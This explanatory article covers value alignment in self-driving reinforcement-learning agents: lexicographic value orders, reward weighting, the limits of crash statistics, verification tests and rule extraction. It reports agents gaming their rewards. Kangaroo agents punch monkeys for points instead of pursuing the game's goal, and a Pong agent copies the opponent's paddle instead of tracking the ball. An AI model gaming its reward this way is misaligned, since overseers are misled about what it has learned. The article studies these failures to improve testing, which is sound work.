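# Explaining the ethical decisions of self-driving agents: what extracted rules show about value alignment

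## What does it mean for a driving agent to follow an order of values?

The software that decides when a self-driving car accelerates, brakes and steers is called an *agent*, whether it controls a real car or a marker on a simulated grid. Engineers can write an agent's behaviour by hand or let the agent learn it by trial and error. An agent that learns can drive very well, but nobody has written down its behaviour, so nobody can look up why the car slows for one pedestrian and not for another. Research on explaining such agents tries to produce a readable account of what they have learned. One purpose is to let people judge whether the agent ranks the things they care about (such as a pedestrian's safety, a passenger's comfort and getting to the destination) in the order they intended.

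*Value alignment* is the agreement of an agent's behaviour with a stated set of human values. People often use the phrase too loosely for anyone to check whether an agent is aligned. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, a group working mainly in Barcelona and Brussels, have defined it exactly for agents that must respect several values at once, and have tried it out on a very small simulated car. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, presented at a workshop in May 2023, describes the method and the car. The peer-reviewed version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026 and uses the same car and three values.

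### Everyday choices

Public argument about the ethics of self-driving cars has often centred on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose whom a runaway vehicle kills. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that it keeps experts from seeing other design choices that matter far more morally, and that the way to find those choices is to examine the mathematics of how the vehicles learn. Crashes in which every option harms someone are rare. Cars routinely choose how fast to pass a pedestrian near the kerb, how much distance to keep, and when to give way at a crossing. Giving the pedestrian more room or time makes the passenger's trip longer. Each choice is small, but together they determine how safe a street is for pedestrians.

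Existing safety benchmarks mostly do not cover these choices. They compare an automated vehicle with a model of a competent and careful human driver in situations where a collision threatens. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) points out that such situations are ethically straightforward, because everybody benefits if the car avoids the crash. But when the car passes the pedestrian at the kerb, somebody gives something up however it drives, and an order of values is supposed to determine who.

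### Situations, actions and rewards

In the workshop paper, a car drives across a grid of cells to reach a destination. Two pedestrians walk around the grid, and some cells are bumpy. A *situation* (called a "state" in the technical literature) consists of the positions of the car and both pedestrians. An *action* is a move up, left or right at speed 0, 1 or 2, where the speed is the number of cells the car jumps in one time step. The pedestrians always walk counter-clockwise, on the pavement or on crosswalks. Everything is predictable except two parts of their behavior. They pick at random between the crosswalk to their left and the one in front, and at one particular cell they pause for a step half of the time.

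The car learns by *reinforcement learning*, which *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) describes as a loop. The agent acts, receives a positive, negative or zero reward, observes how its action changed the environment, and acts again. Over many repetitions, it settles on the sequence of actions that collects the most reward. The *reward function* is the list of numbers that the designer attaches to actions and outcomes. The agent learns a *policy*, which *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines as a prescription of what to do in each possible state. The optimal policy is the one that accumulates the most reward, and in this framework "rational" means only following that policy. The agent has no separate goal of being good or reaching a destination, so the designer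 must express everything they want through the reward function.

The grid-world car has three reward functions, one for each value:

- *Achievement*: 14 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other step, so dawdling costs something.
- *Comfort*: −10 for driving over a bumpy cell, otherwise 0.
- *Safety*: −10 for running into a pedestrian, otherwise 0.

A policy's *value vector* is the three totals it can expect to collect over a whole journey, one for each column. The best possible total for comfort or safety is 0, since those columns contain only penalties. The penalty is the same for a bump as for a pedestrian, so the priority of people over bumps has to come from something other than the rewards.

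*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how adding the three columns together and training the car on the sum can go wrong. Suppose a permanent obstacle blocks the only way to the goal. Each step of waiting carries a small penalty and a collision carries a large one, but once the accumulated waiting penalty exceeds the collision penalty, learning may push the car to crash into the obstacle. With the grid car's unadjusted numbers, this would happen after ten steps of waiting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew et al., 2024) makes the general point that a single-number reward may be a poor tool for alignment when several values or groups of people conflict, and recommends keeping the rewards separate, as a vector.

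### The dictionary rule

Keeping them apart doesn't settle which policy is best. To decide, the Barcelona and Brussels group uses a *value system*, a set of moral values with a total order, meaning that any two values can be compared. The group includes the agent's own goal in the set as the value of achievement, a term from Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. It never lets achievement rank first, on the grounds that the end does not justify the means. For the car, it ranks safety first, then comfort, then achievement.

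An *ethical policy* is then one whose value vector comes first in *lexicographic order*, the order of words in a dictionary. If one policy does better than another on the highest-ranked value, it ranks higher overall. The next value matters only if the two policies tie, just as the second letters of two words affect their order only when the first letters match.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with a world with one situation and four possible actions, where value 3 ranks highest, then value 1, then value 2. The table gives the rewards, the resulting order, and what happens when one multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results.

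| Action | Rewards for values 1, 2, 3 | Place in the order | Sum with weights (10, 1, 100) | Sum with weights (3, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, −1) | fourth | −46 | 15 |
| 2 | (1, −2, 8) | second | 808 | 33 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 8) | first | 843 | 47 |
| 4 | (5, 3, 2) | third | 253 | 26 |

Actions 2 and 3 both score 8 on value 3, more than the other two actions. Value 1 breaks the tie: action 3 scores 4 and action 2 scores 1, so action 3 is the ethical choice. Value 2 isn't needed. The rule is strict enough that action 2 ranks above action 4 despite scoring much lower on values 1 and 2.

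Both sets of weights pick action 3 and reproduce the full ranking. It isn't obvious that weights can do this, because in a weighted sum enough of a minor value can make up for a loss in a major one, which dictionary order never allows. The paper proves that suitable weights always exist in a finite world. With two values, the proof gives the lower one a weight of 1. For every policy that falls short on the higher value, it divides the policy's gain on the lower value by its loss on the higher. It then sets the higher value's weight slightly above the largest such ratio over all policies and situations, so that no available gain can outweigh the loss. With three or more values, the proof merges the lower ones into a single weighted sum and repeats the argument. A largest ratio must exist in a finite world because there are only finitely many ways to assign an action to each situation. Where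 losses can be arbitrarily small, the ratio may grow without limit, and there may be no large enough weight.

Under this definition, an ethical policy is the best one available, but it isn't necessarily blameless. If every policy sometimes hit a pedestrian, the one that did so least often would count as ethical. The 2022 paper, which dealt with one moral value at a time, was stricter. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues required an ethical policy to comply with every norm belonging to that value, and they had to assume that such a policy exists, on the principle that ought implies can.

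The other consequence is that the first value takes absolute priority. On the grid, the agent can always find a route without collisions, so putting safety first only makes the trip longer. But on a real road, every metre of driving carries some small risk to somebody. An agent that strictly put safety first and used achievement only to break ties would minimise that risk by staying parked. Anyone who uses a strict order outside a toy world therefore has to specify how small a difference in safety must be to count as a tie.

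### Turning three rewards into one

An agent could in principle learn with three rewards at once, but algorithms for a single reward are simpler and there are many of them. So the group changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. They compute weights that combine the three rewards into one number, so that any agent that maximises it will behave ethically. Rodríguez Soto's thesis describes this as designing an environment in which ethical behaviour is in the agent's own interest. The procedure, called *ethical embedding*, has three steps.

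Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its three totals. The points that score highest for at least one choice of weights lie on the outer surface of the set of points, called the *convex hull*. The algorithm keeps the policies that score highest for some choice of weights that are all positive. By the theorem above, these always include any policy that is lexicographically best. For the car, this leaves 14 candidate policies.

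The ethical candidate is the one that ranks first under the dictionary rule. For the car, this candidate has the value vector (6, 0, 0), which lists the totals for achievement, comfort and safety in that order. It reaches the destination without hitting a pedestrian or a bump, and it is the only candidate that does best on both safety and comfort.

**Find the weights.** The last step is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are weighted sums. Write V* for the value vector of the ethical policy, V for that of any other candidate, and w for the weights. The program minimises w · V* subject to these conditions:

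- w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for each of the other candidates, where ε is some small positive number;
- every weight is greater than 0;
- the weight of achievement is exactly 1, so that the agent's original goal keeps its original rewards.

The first condition matters most because it requires the ethical policy to outperform every other policy by at least a small margin. For the car, the program returned the weights (1, 0.75, 0.55).

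An agent then learned from the single weighted reward with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of situation and action. Its totals settled at (6, 0, 0), as the theory predicts. The policy that optimises only achievement has a value vector of (10, −20, −7.5). Under the weights it scores 10 − 15 − 4.125, or about −9.1, against 6 for the ethical policy. Arrival adds 14 and each earlier step subtracts 1, so the ethical policy takes eight steps before arriving, four more than the achievement-only policy.

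The paper seems inconsistent about which of the selfish policy's losses is for comfort and which is for safety. The vector lists comfort before safety, which would make the losses −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety. The paper's text mentions safety first and then gives the losses as −20 and −7.5, which suggests the reverse. The vector is probably right. Bumps do not move, so a fixed route hits the same number of them every time, and two bumps at −10 each make exactly −20. Pedestrians move at random, and an average of three collisions in four journeys makes −7.5. The sentence that sets out the penalties also seems to swap comfort and safety, but this doesn't matter because both penalties are −10.

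### What the weights mean

If the weights follow the same order as the rewards, comfort has a weight of 0.75 and safety a weight of 0.55, even though safety ranks above comfort in the value system. The agent would then train on a reward with a penalty of 7.5 for a bump and 5.5 for a pedestrian.

The method permits this, although it looks like a mistake. The linear program only has to find weights that make one policy beat thirteen others on one particular street, and those weights need not resemble the ranking. In the car's case, minimising has no effect on the choice, because the quantity to minimise, w · (6, 0, 0), equals 6 whatever the weights of comfort and safety are. Any pair that satisfies the conditions is as good as any other. The weights can also depart from the ranking in the four-action example. The weights (1, 5, 1), which are not in the paper, give the lowest-ranked value five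 times the weight of either of the others, and action 3 still wins with 27 points against 24 for action 1.

So one cannot infer the order of values from the weights, and on this street one can infer only part of it from the car's behaviour. A single policy is best for both safety and comfort, so the car drives the same way whichever of the two ranks higher, and one can tell only that both rank above achievement. The abstract of the 2026 version reports that the ethical behaviour differs with the ordering of the values. On the workshop paper's street, it could differ only if achievement moved up to second place.

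On a different street, where every route takes equally long and leads either over one bump or into one pedestrian, an agent that still maximised the old weighted reward would hit the pedestrian. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the environment for which the designer computed the weights. The designer would have to recompute them for the new street. So an agent that learned from a reward proven to put safety first in one environment may not put safety first in another.

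Some researchers take the weights to be the value system itself. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses the same car environment but describes each person's value system as a set of positive weights that sum to 1. The researchers trained a learning algorithm on the car's three rewards, tried 50 evenly spaced combinations of weights, and also ended up with 14 policies. They treat the true set of best policies as unknown, since their algorithm only approximates it. On this view, the weights set how much comfort makes up for a given amount of danger, and some amount always does. They accept the label "welfarist utilitarian" for this. People who think no amount of comfort can justify hitting someone will prefer the dictionary order. Those who worry that such an order would keep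 the car parked may prefer weights, but they then have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for other benefits.

Some proposals avoid fixing one order in advance. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir concede that a function which perfectly combines several values is difficult to define. Instead, they compute all the *Pareto-optimal* options, roughly those that no alternative beats on every value, and let the people in charge choose. For instance, of the three vectors (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3), only (5, 0) is eliminated. The dictionary rule would then choose (7, 2) or (6, 3), depending on which value ranks first.

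Current standards specify the road types, weather and speeds in which an automated vehicle can operate safely. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes adding ethical and social boundaries to these functional ones. The ranking of values could then change with the setting, so a school street might call for a different order from a motorway. Anyone checking such a car would need to know which order applied at the time.

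### What the guarantee assumes, and what it costs

The method's formal claim is that every policy that is optimal under the weighted reward is ethical in the original environment with three rewards. The workshop paper had "guaranteeing" in its title, and the journal version has "provably incentivising". The newer wording is more exact because the proof is about what the environment rewards, and the result applies to a trained agent only if several other conditions hold.

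The world must have a finite number of situations and actions, and in the car's case the agent observes each situation completely. The designer also needs a working model of that world, including how often pedestrians pause or turn, because computing the convex hull requires calculating the expected outcome of each action. These conditions all hold by design in a grid, but not in a city.

The rewards must capture the values, and even the toy car's rewards are open to criticism on this point. The safety reward is −10 for hitting a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, so driving past someone at full speed, one cell away, carries no penalty. A policy with a perfect safety score may therefore leave no margin, although most everyday choices in traffic are about how much margin to leave. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes the safety reward as the definition of safety.

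Designers can learn the rewards from people instead of writing the numbers by hand, but this introduces other errors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this approach on the car with a simulated society of 28 members, who compared pairs of recorded journeys and reported which was better for each value. The learned rewards agreed with the members' judgements on about 89 per cent of the test pairs for achievement, 88 per cent for safety and only 75 per cent for comfort. Real people are unlikely to be easier to learn from, since the simulated members had stable preferences and the researchers had programmed what each value meant. In the 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues raise the more basic worry that learning from observed human behaviour may align an agent with human habits, which need not be ethical.

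The theorem also applies only if training finds the optimal policy. Q-learning with a table did so on the small grid. Agents for realistic driving replace the table with a neural network, and there is in general no proof that training then finds the best policy. An agent that falls slightly short of the optimum can do worse on any of the values, including the top one.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how long the computation takes on a synthetic grid that gains a dimension with every additional value. They ran 64 configurations ten times each, with two to nine values and two to nine cells along each side, on a 12-core machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Half of the configurations took at most ten seconds, and 13 took more than ten hours. With seven cells along each side, the first step took an average of 5.8 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 696 seconds with six, and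 17,272 seconds (almost five hours) with seven. Choosing the ethical policy and solving the linear program took a few thousandths of a second each. A designer who changes only the order of the values can reuse the result of the slow first step.

The authors conclude that computation time grows exponentially with the number of values. Part of that growth comes from their design, in which each added value also multiplies the number of situations by seven. Going from four values to seven raised the number of situations from 2,401 to 823,543 and the time by a factor of about 3,000, so the time per situation rose only about ninefold. This helps little in real driving, where the number of situations is the larger problem and three values would not cover everything people want from a car.

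### One decision or a whole policy

Suppose the car stands still while a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk ahead, and a passenger asks why. The answer needs to cover only this situation and the actions available in it: driving on risked a penalty of 10 on safety, and waiting took one step. Such an answer explains a *decision*, and it is what a passenger or an accident investigator usually wants.

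Explaining why a car waits in one situation reveals little about how it orders its values. A car that ranks safety first would wait here, but so would one that ranks comfort first and safety second, or one whose weighted sum happens to favour waiting in this case but not in a slightly different one. To tell them apart, we need an account of what the agent does in all the situations where the values conflict. That means explaining its *policy*. A policy prescribes an action for every possible situation, so an explanation of it has to hold in general, including for situations that nobody has watched the car encounter.

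Q-learning produces a table of every situation and action, which is in one sense a complete description of the grid-world car's policy. But the table is too long to read easily, since a grid of fifty cells with a car and two pedestrians would have up to 125,000 situations. It also contains only one estimate for each action in a situation, because training used only the weighted sum, so a reader could not separate the contribution of safety from that of comfort. A useful explanation of the policy has to be short enough to read, which means leaving out detail, and someone must then check that the omitted situations were not the important ones. Some researchers derive such an explanation afterwards by extracting logical rules from the recorded choices of a car of this kind, while others write the norms into the agent from the start.

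## Why is good behaviour in tests not enough to show aligned values?

The obvious way to find out whether a self-driving car protects pedestrians is to count how many it hits, first in thousands of simulated encounters and then over millions of miles of real traffic. Engineers can do this without reading the car's policy, and the count measures what people care about. An explanation describes the agent and can be wrong, so anyone who wants explanations needs to say what a good driving record does not show.

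### How much a clean record proves

If an agent has probability p of a collision in each test run, the probability that it completes n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, n collision-free runs rule out any p for which this probability is below 0.05. For large n, the largest p that remains is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 simulations without a failure, p could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If each simulation is one encounter with a pedestrian, a taxi that meets 1,000 pedestrians a week could hit an average of three a week and still have had a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test.

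Deaths per mile are so rare that the same formula requires very long test distances. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND started from the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

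Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now almost covered that distance. It lists about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Even with no deaths, that mileage would only show a death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate RAND's calculation started from. The national average is also a poor comparison for this fleet, which according to Quartz (2026) drives only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. And the formula assumes that the driver never changes, while companies update their software as the miles accumulate.

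For serious injuries, which are more common, the evidence is much better. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. A 95 per cent interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent if the human benchmark is right. In an earlier statement covering 220 million miles up to March, Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction. Quartz reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

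A low crash rate in tests is evidence that a car ranks pedestrians' safety first. But we would expect the same result from a car that ranks something else first, as long as the two priorities rarely conflict.

### Same tests, different priorities

Two hypothetical agents drive towards a crosswalk at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Agent A ranks the pedestrian's safety above the passenger's comfort. Agent B ranks them the other way round and never brakes harder than 2 m/s², which passengers barely notice. At that rate, a car needs 25 metres to stop.

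In every test, the pedestrian steps out at least 30 metres ahead, and both agents brake gently and stop in time. Their traces are identical, and would also be identical in another thousand tests of this kind.

Then a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. Stopping from 10 m/s in that distance takes a deceleration of 10²/(2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s², which is unpleasant for the passenger but well within what ordinary brakes can do. Agent A brakes that hard and stops. Agent B keeps to its limit of 2 m/s² and reaches the pedestrian at √(10² − 2 × 2 × 15), or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

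The 3/n formula doesn't help here because it covers only situations that turn up as often in the tests as on the road. Even a random sample might miss the conflict. If pedestrians step out this close once in 10,000 encounters, about nine in ten samples of 1,000 encounters will contain no such case.

A tester who thought of the 15-metre case could expose Agent B with a single run. But testers would have to think of that case, and of every other way two values can conflict on a street. Someone who could read Agent B's policy would find a limit on braking with no exception for pedestrians, and would know at once which test to run. This is probably the best argument for explaining policies, and it supports using explanations to guide testing more than to replace it.

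### When the reward is wrong

An agent can also do well in tests because the tests measure the wrong thing. Researchers often judge a driving agent by the reward it collects, or by a similar measure, and the reward may not express what they wanted. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose designers gave it a large bonus for overtaking. The reward also included safety terms, but the more the car overtook, the more it crashed.

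This seems to be a common problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten in detail, usually after writing to the researchers for information missing from the papers. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the rest of its learning problem.

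Knox and colleagues' simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so a sensible reward function should give it the higher total. The researchers could calculate both totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the higher total to the crash.

A second check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Write p for the share of trips that succeed. The break-even point is where

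G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

with G standing for the total reward of a journey. Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores 10 and a crash scores −90. Then p is 0.9, and a car that crashes on one trip in ten does exactly as well as a parked one. If it crashes any less than that, the reward function favours driving.

Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with rough figures for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked car.

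There is a good reason for such lenient numbers. An agent crashes constantly early in training, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size as the driving improves, or start from a policy that already drives tolerably. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the numbers until the car's behaviour looked right. The resulting numbers may work in the situations the designers watched and fail in others.

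In 13 of the 19 publications, agents also received rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages pointless weaving, but it also discourages moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

These were research prototypes, and one of them drove in a racing video game, so the figures are not evidence about commercial fleets. A lenient reward also doesn't always produce a reckless car. An agent that can avoid a collision without giving anything up will do so even if the penalty is tiny. The penalty's size matters when avoiding the collision means giving something up, which is the kind of situation that distinguishes Agent A from Agent B. The training guarantee in the previous section doesn't show aligned values either, because it takes the rewards as given.

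### Two agents trained on ethical rewards

If ordinary rewards leave ethics out, researchers can try adding it and measuring the result, as Li and Okhrin (2025) did in *Learning to Drive Ethically* with an agent called EthicAR. The agent learns to maximise its reward while keeping a separate *cost* below a fixed limit. The reward covers speed, progress, smoothness, arrival and collisions. The cost is based on the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It combines the average risk, the inequality of risk between road users, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer.

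Li and Okhrin also trained a "selfish" version, whose cost counts only the risk to the car itself, and a "standard" agent with no cost. All the agents learned in a simulator from 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and then drove through 75 new ones. The table gives the average risk to other road users in the new scenes. It includes a variant of EthicAR without the network layers that let the agent take earlier moments into account.

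| Agent | Cost used in training | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | ethical | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR | selfish | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Variant without memory | ethical | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Variant without memory | selfish | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Standard | none | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

The full agent with the ethical cost did best at every limit. At the limit of 0.6, however, its results varied by ±0.074 and the selfish version's by ±0.070, much more than the 0.028 gap between their averages. In the variant without memory, the selfish version posed less risk to other people than the ethical one at all three limits. Li and Okhrin plausibly attribute some of their odd results to ineffective training. They also point out that a car that avoids danger to itself drives more smoothly and so protects the people around it. Either way,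 a tester who saw only these scores couldn't reliably tell which agent had learned from which cost.

The standard agent is a weak baseline. Its reward gives 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those two numbers, an agent that arrived on three trips out of eight and hit somebody on the other five would total zero, the same as a parked car. EthicAR has the same reward, so most of its caution has to come from its cost limit.

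Another problem is that Li and Okhrin scored the agents with the risk formula they had used in training. This formula sets the probability of a collision to zero unless the car's planned path overlaps with the other road user's predicted path, so a planned pass a few centimetres from a cyclist counts as no risk. In one test scene, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road while the other agents squeezed past. That was considerate driving, but we can't tell from the risk score whether the agent would stay behind cyclists in general or did so because of something particular to that road.

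So the experiment shows that a limit on a measure of risk can reduce that measure in unfamiliar scenes. It shows little about what the agent would do if protecting a pedestrian meant endangering its passenger. Li and Okhrin weighted all road users equally in the cost and left pedestrian priority as a possible adjustment.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, studied dilemmas directly. Their agent takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each represented by 40 numbers, and labelled the correct action under two moral theories. The "utilitarian" answer was whichever action hit the fewest pedestrians. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course.

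The agent reliably learned the Kantian answer, but a program that ignored its inputs and gave the same answer 200 times would get the same score. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the condition as a check that the training worked and don't claim that the agent uses Kantian reasoning. But "Kantian agent, perfect score" would look impressive in a table, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone that it isn't evidence of such reasoning.

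The utilitarian agent learned partly from human feedback. Two raters compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the largest part of the reward. The trained agent agreed with the utilitarian labels in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the full set of 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent on that set. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that figure, so it presumably comes from the training curve and isn't strictly comparable with the 42.5 per cent.

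Mbrice and colleagues' interpretation is that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the agent faithfully learned this. That might be true, but the agent sometimes swerved right and never left, which a preference for self-sacrifice or inaction doesn't obviously explain. They also report that the model of the raters' preferences overfitted, meaning that it picked up noise in the raters' answers. With only two raters, noise is a plausible explanation for the low score. The score fits both explanations, so choosing between them would require finding out which features of a scenario the agent responds to.

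### A fault that the score did not show

The clearest example of what reading a policy can add comes from the video game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built an agent that makes decisions in readable stages. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, and chooses its move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations.

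The agent played well, but when the researchers read its tree, they found that it compared the height of its own paddle with that of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent had a correlation of 99.6 per cent, so an agent that copied the opponent was nearly always in the right place.

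The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and the agent dropped to the level of random play. So did ordinary neural-network agents that had learned the normal game, which suggests that they had picked up the same shortcut. The researchers had previously made importance maps for those neural-network agents to show which parts of the screen most affected their decisions. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

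Delfosse and colleagues repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training it again. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent. In the normal game, the faulty agent averaged 17.2 points and the repaired one 17.5, with a spread of almost two points either way, so nobody could have found the fault by comparing those scores.

In Kangaroo, another game in the study, agents also reached respectable scores without pursuing the game's goal, but here the cause was the reward. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. Agents therefore stayed downstairs and punched monkeys, without finishing a level. An extra reward for moving towards the baby fixed this.

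A fault like the one in Pong could also occur in traffic. A car might learn to slow down at crosswalks because the car in front slows down, and do well until it is the first to arrive. But the Pong example supports explanation only up to a point, since the importance maps were explanations too, and they misled people. The tree was better because it gave the researchers an exact hypothesis about what the agent was using, which they could test by hiding the opponent. The game also had only a handful of objects, and the researchers had chosen which distances and speeds the tree could use. A fault that involved anything else might not have shown up in the tree. Reading a tree by eye has limits as well, although a solver can check some extracted trees against every possible input.

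### Judging by outcomes alone

One could object that a car's reasons for acting don't matter if few people get hurt. Knowing that the car had the right priorities doesn't help an injured pedestrian, and a family whose child is alive because a car stopped has no reason to care whether it stopped for the child or for the passenger's comfort. We license human drivers without examining how their brains make decisions. If a fleet causes far fewer serious injuries than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road until someone can explain its policy would lead to avoidable deaths.

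Koopman makes a similar argument about counting crashes in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect, so human drivers keep hitting it from behind. The robotaxi might not be at fault in any of these crashes, yet it might have twice as many crashes in total as a human driver. Koopman is writing about blame, not values, but by the same reasoning, good priorities don't make up for a bad crash rate.

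This argument seems right for deciding whether to allow a fleet that already has a long record. Outcomes can also reveal something about values if we break them down by who was hurt. If a car protected its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk, the pedestrian figures would show it, and the reported 93 per cent fall in pedestrian injury crashes is evidence against this.

But the argument needs a record, which takes a long time to build. It doesn't help someone decide whether to release an agent that has driven only in simulation, or whether to trust new software in a city with different streets. Both decisions depend on what the agent will do in situations it hasn't encountered. Someone who cares only about outcomes still has to predict them, so they have a practical reason to want an explanation of what the agent responds to, as long as it improves their predictions.

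### A driver's test for values

There may be an easier way to predict how an agent will behave than reading its policy or waiting for it to crash. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a short test of values, with questions chosen so that only an aligned agent can answer them all correctly. They count an agent as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, or comes within a set margin of the optimum from every situation.

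The method assumes that the agent maximises its own reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the human also uses. Each time the human prefers one journey to another, the preference rules out every set of weights that would give the second journey an equal or higher score. Together, these preferences define a region of acceptable weights, so the tester doesn't need to find the agent's exact weights. Many of the preferences are redundant because others imply them, and the tester can drop those and use the rest as the test.

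On a small grid with a green goal, white ground and blue water, two questions are enough to check an agent's values. The first tests whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more white cells, and the second whether it prefers white cells to blue ones. For Agents A and B, one question would be enough, asking whether the agent prefers to brake hard and stop before reaching the pedestrian or to brake gently and fail to stop in time.

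Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a simple driving simulator. When a program with a known reward function supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. When the preferences came from real people in a small pilot study, the test was right 72 per cent of the time. That is far too low for approving a car to drive on the road, though the study was only a first attempt.

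The guarantee depends heavily on what information the tester can get from the agent. A trained policy usually outputs only an action for its current situation, so the tester can't use it to rank two journeys. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only query the agent's actions, because an agent that chooses at random between several actions may act correctly in the test and wrongly later. They offer rules of thumb for choosing revealing situations, and some of these did well on small grids, but they can let a misaligned agent through.

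Just as importantly, the test assumes that the agent maximises a reward built from known features. If it does, a handful of questions can establish a great deal about its values, but a trained network may not fit that description. The Pong agent followed the ball badly because it had learned a shortcut that happened to earn points, not because it valued the ball too little. A tester who asked about the ball and the score would have had no reason to hide the opponent's paddle.

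The paper shows that two test environments are enough to verify an agent's alignment, within a chosen margin, in all of the infinitely many environments that have the same situations and reward function. For this to work, the tester must be free to design both test environments and able to obtain the agent's entire policy in each.

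## How can a trained driving policy be turned into logical rules?

People who can't read an agent's policy can often still record what the agent does. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) derived three if-then rules from recordings of a simulated car. The car closely resembles the one in the ethical-embedding papers. The researchers trained it by the same method and again put pedestrians' safety first, but they used obstacles instead of bumps and considered passengers' safety instead of their comfort.

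The rules are a *surrogate*, a simpler model that people can read in place of the policy. They are also a *post hoc explanation*, because the researchers derived them from an already trained agent without changing it.

### How to read a rule

Veronese and colleagues write their rules in *answer set programming* (ASP), a logic language. A programmer lists facts and rules, and a program called a solver works out what follows from them.

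An *atom* is a single statement, such as `ped_pos(down, 3)`, which means that a pedestrian is three cells away in the downward direction. Names that begin with a capital letter, such as `V1`, are *variables*, and the solver tries every allowed value for them. A rule consists of a *head* and a *body* with the sign `:-` between them, which means "if". Here is a made-up example:

`move_slow(V1) :- goal_pos(V1, V2), ped_pos(V1, 1).`

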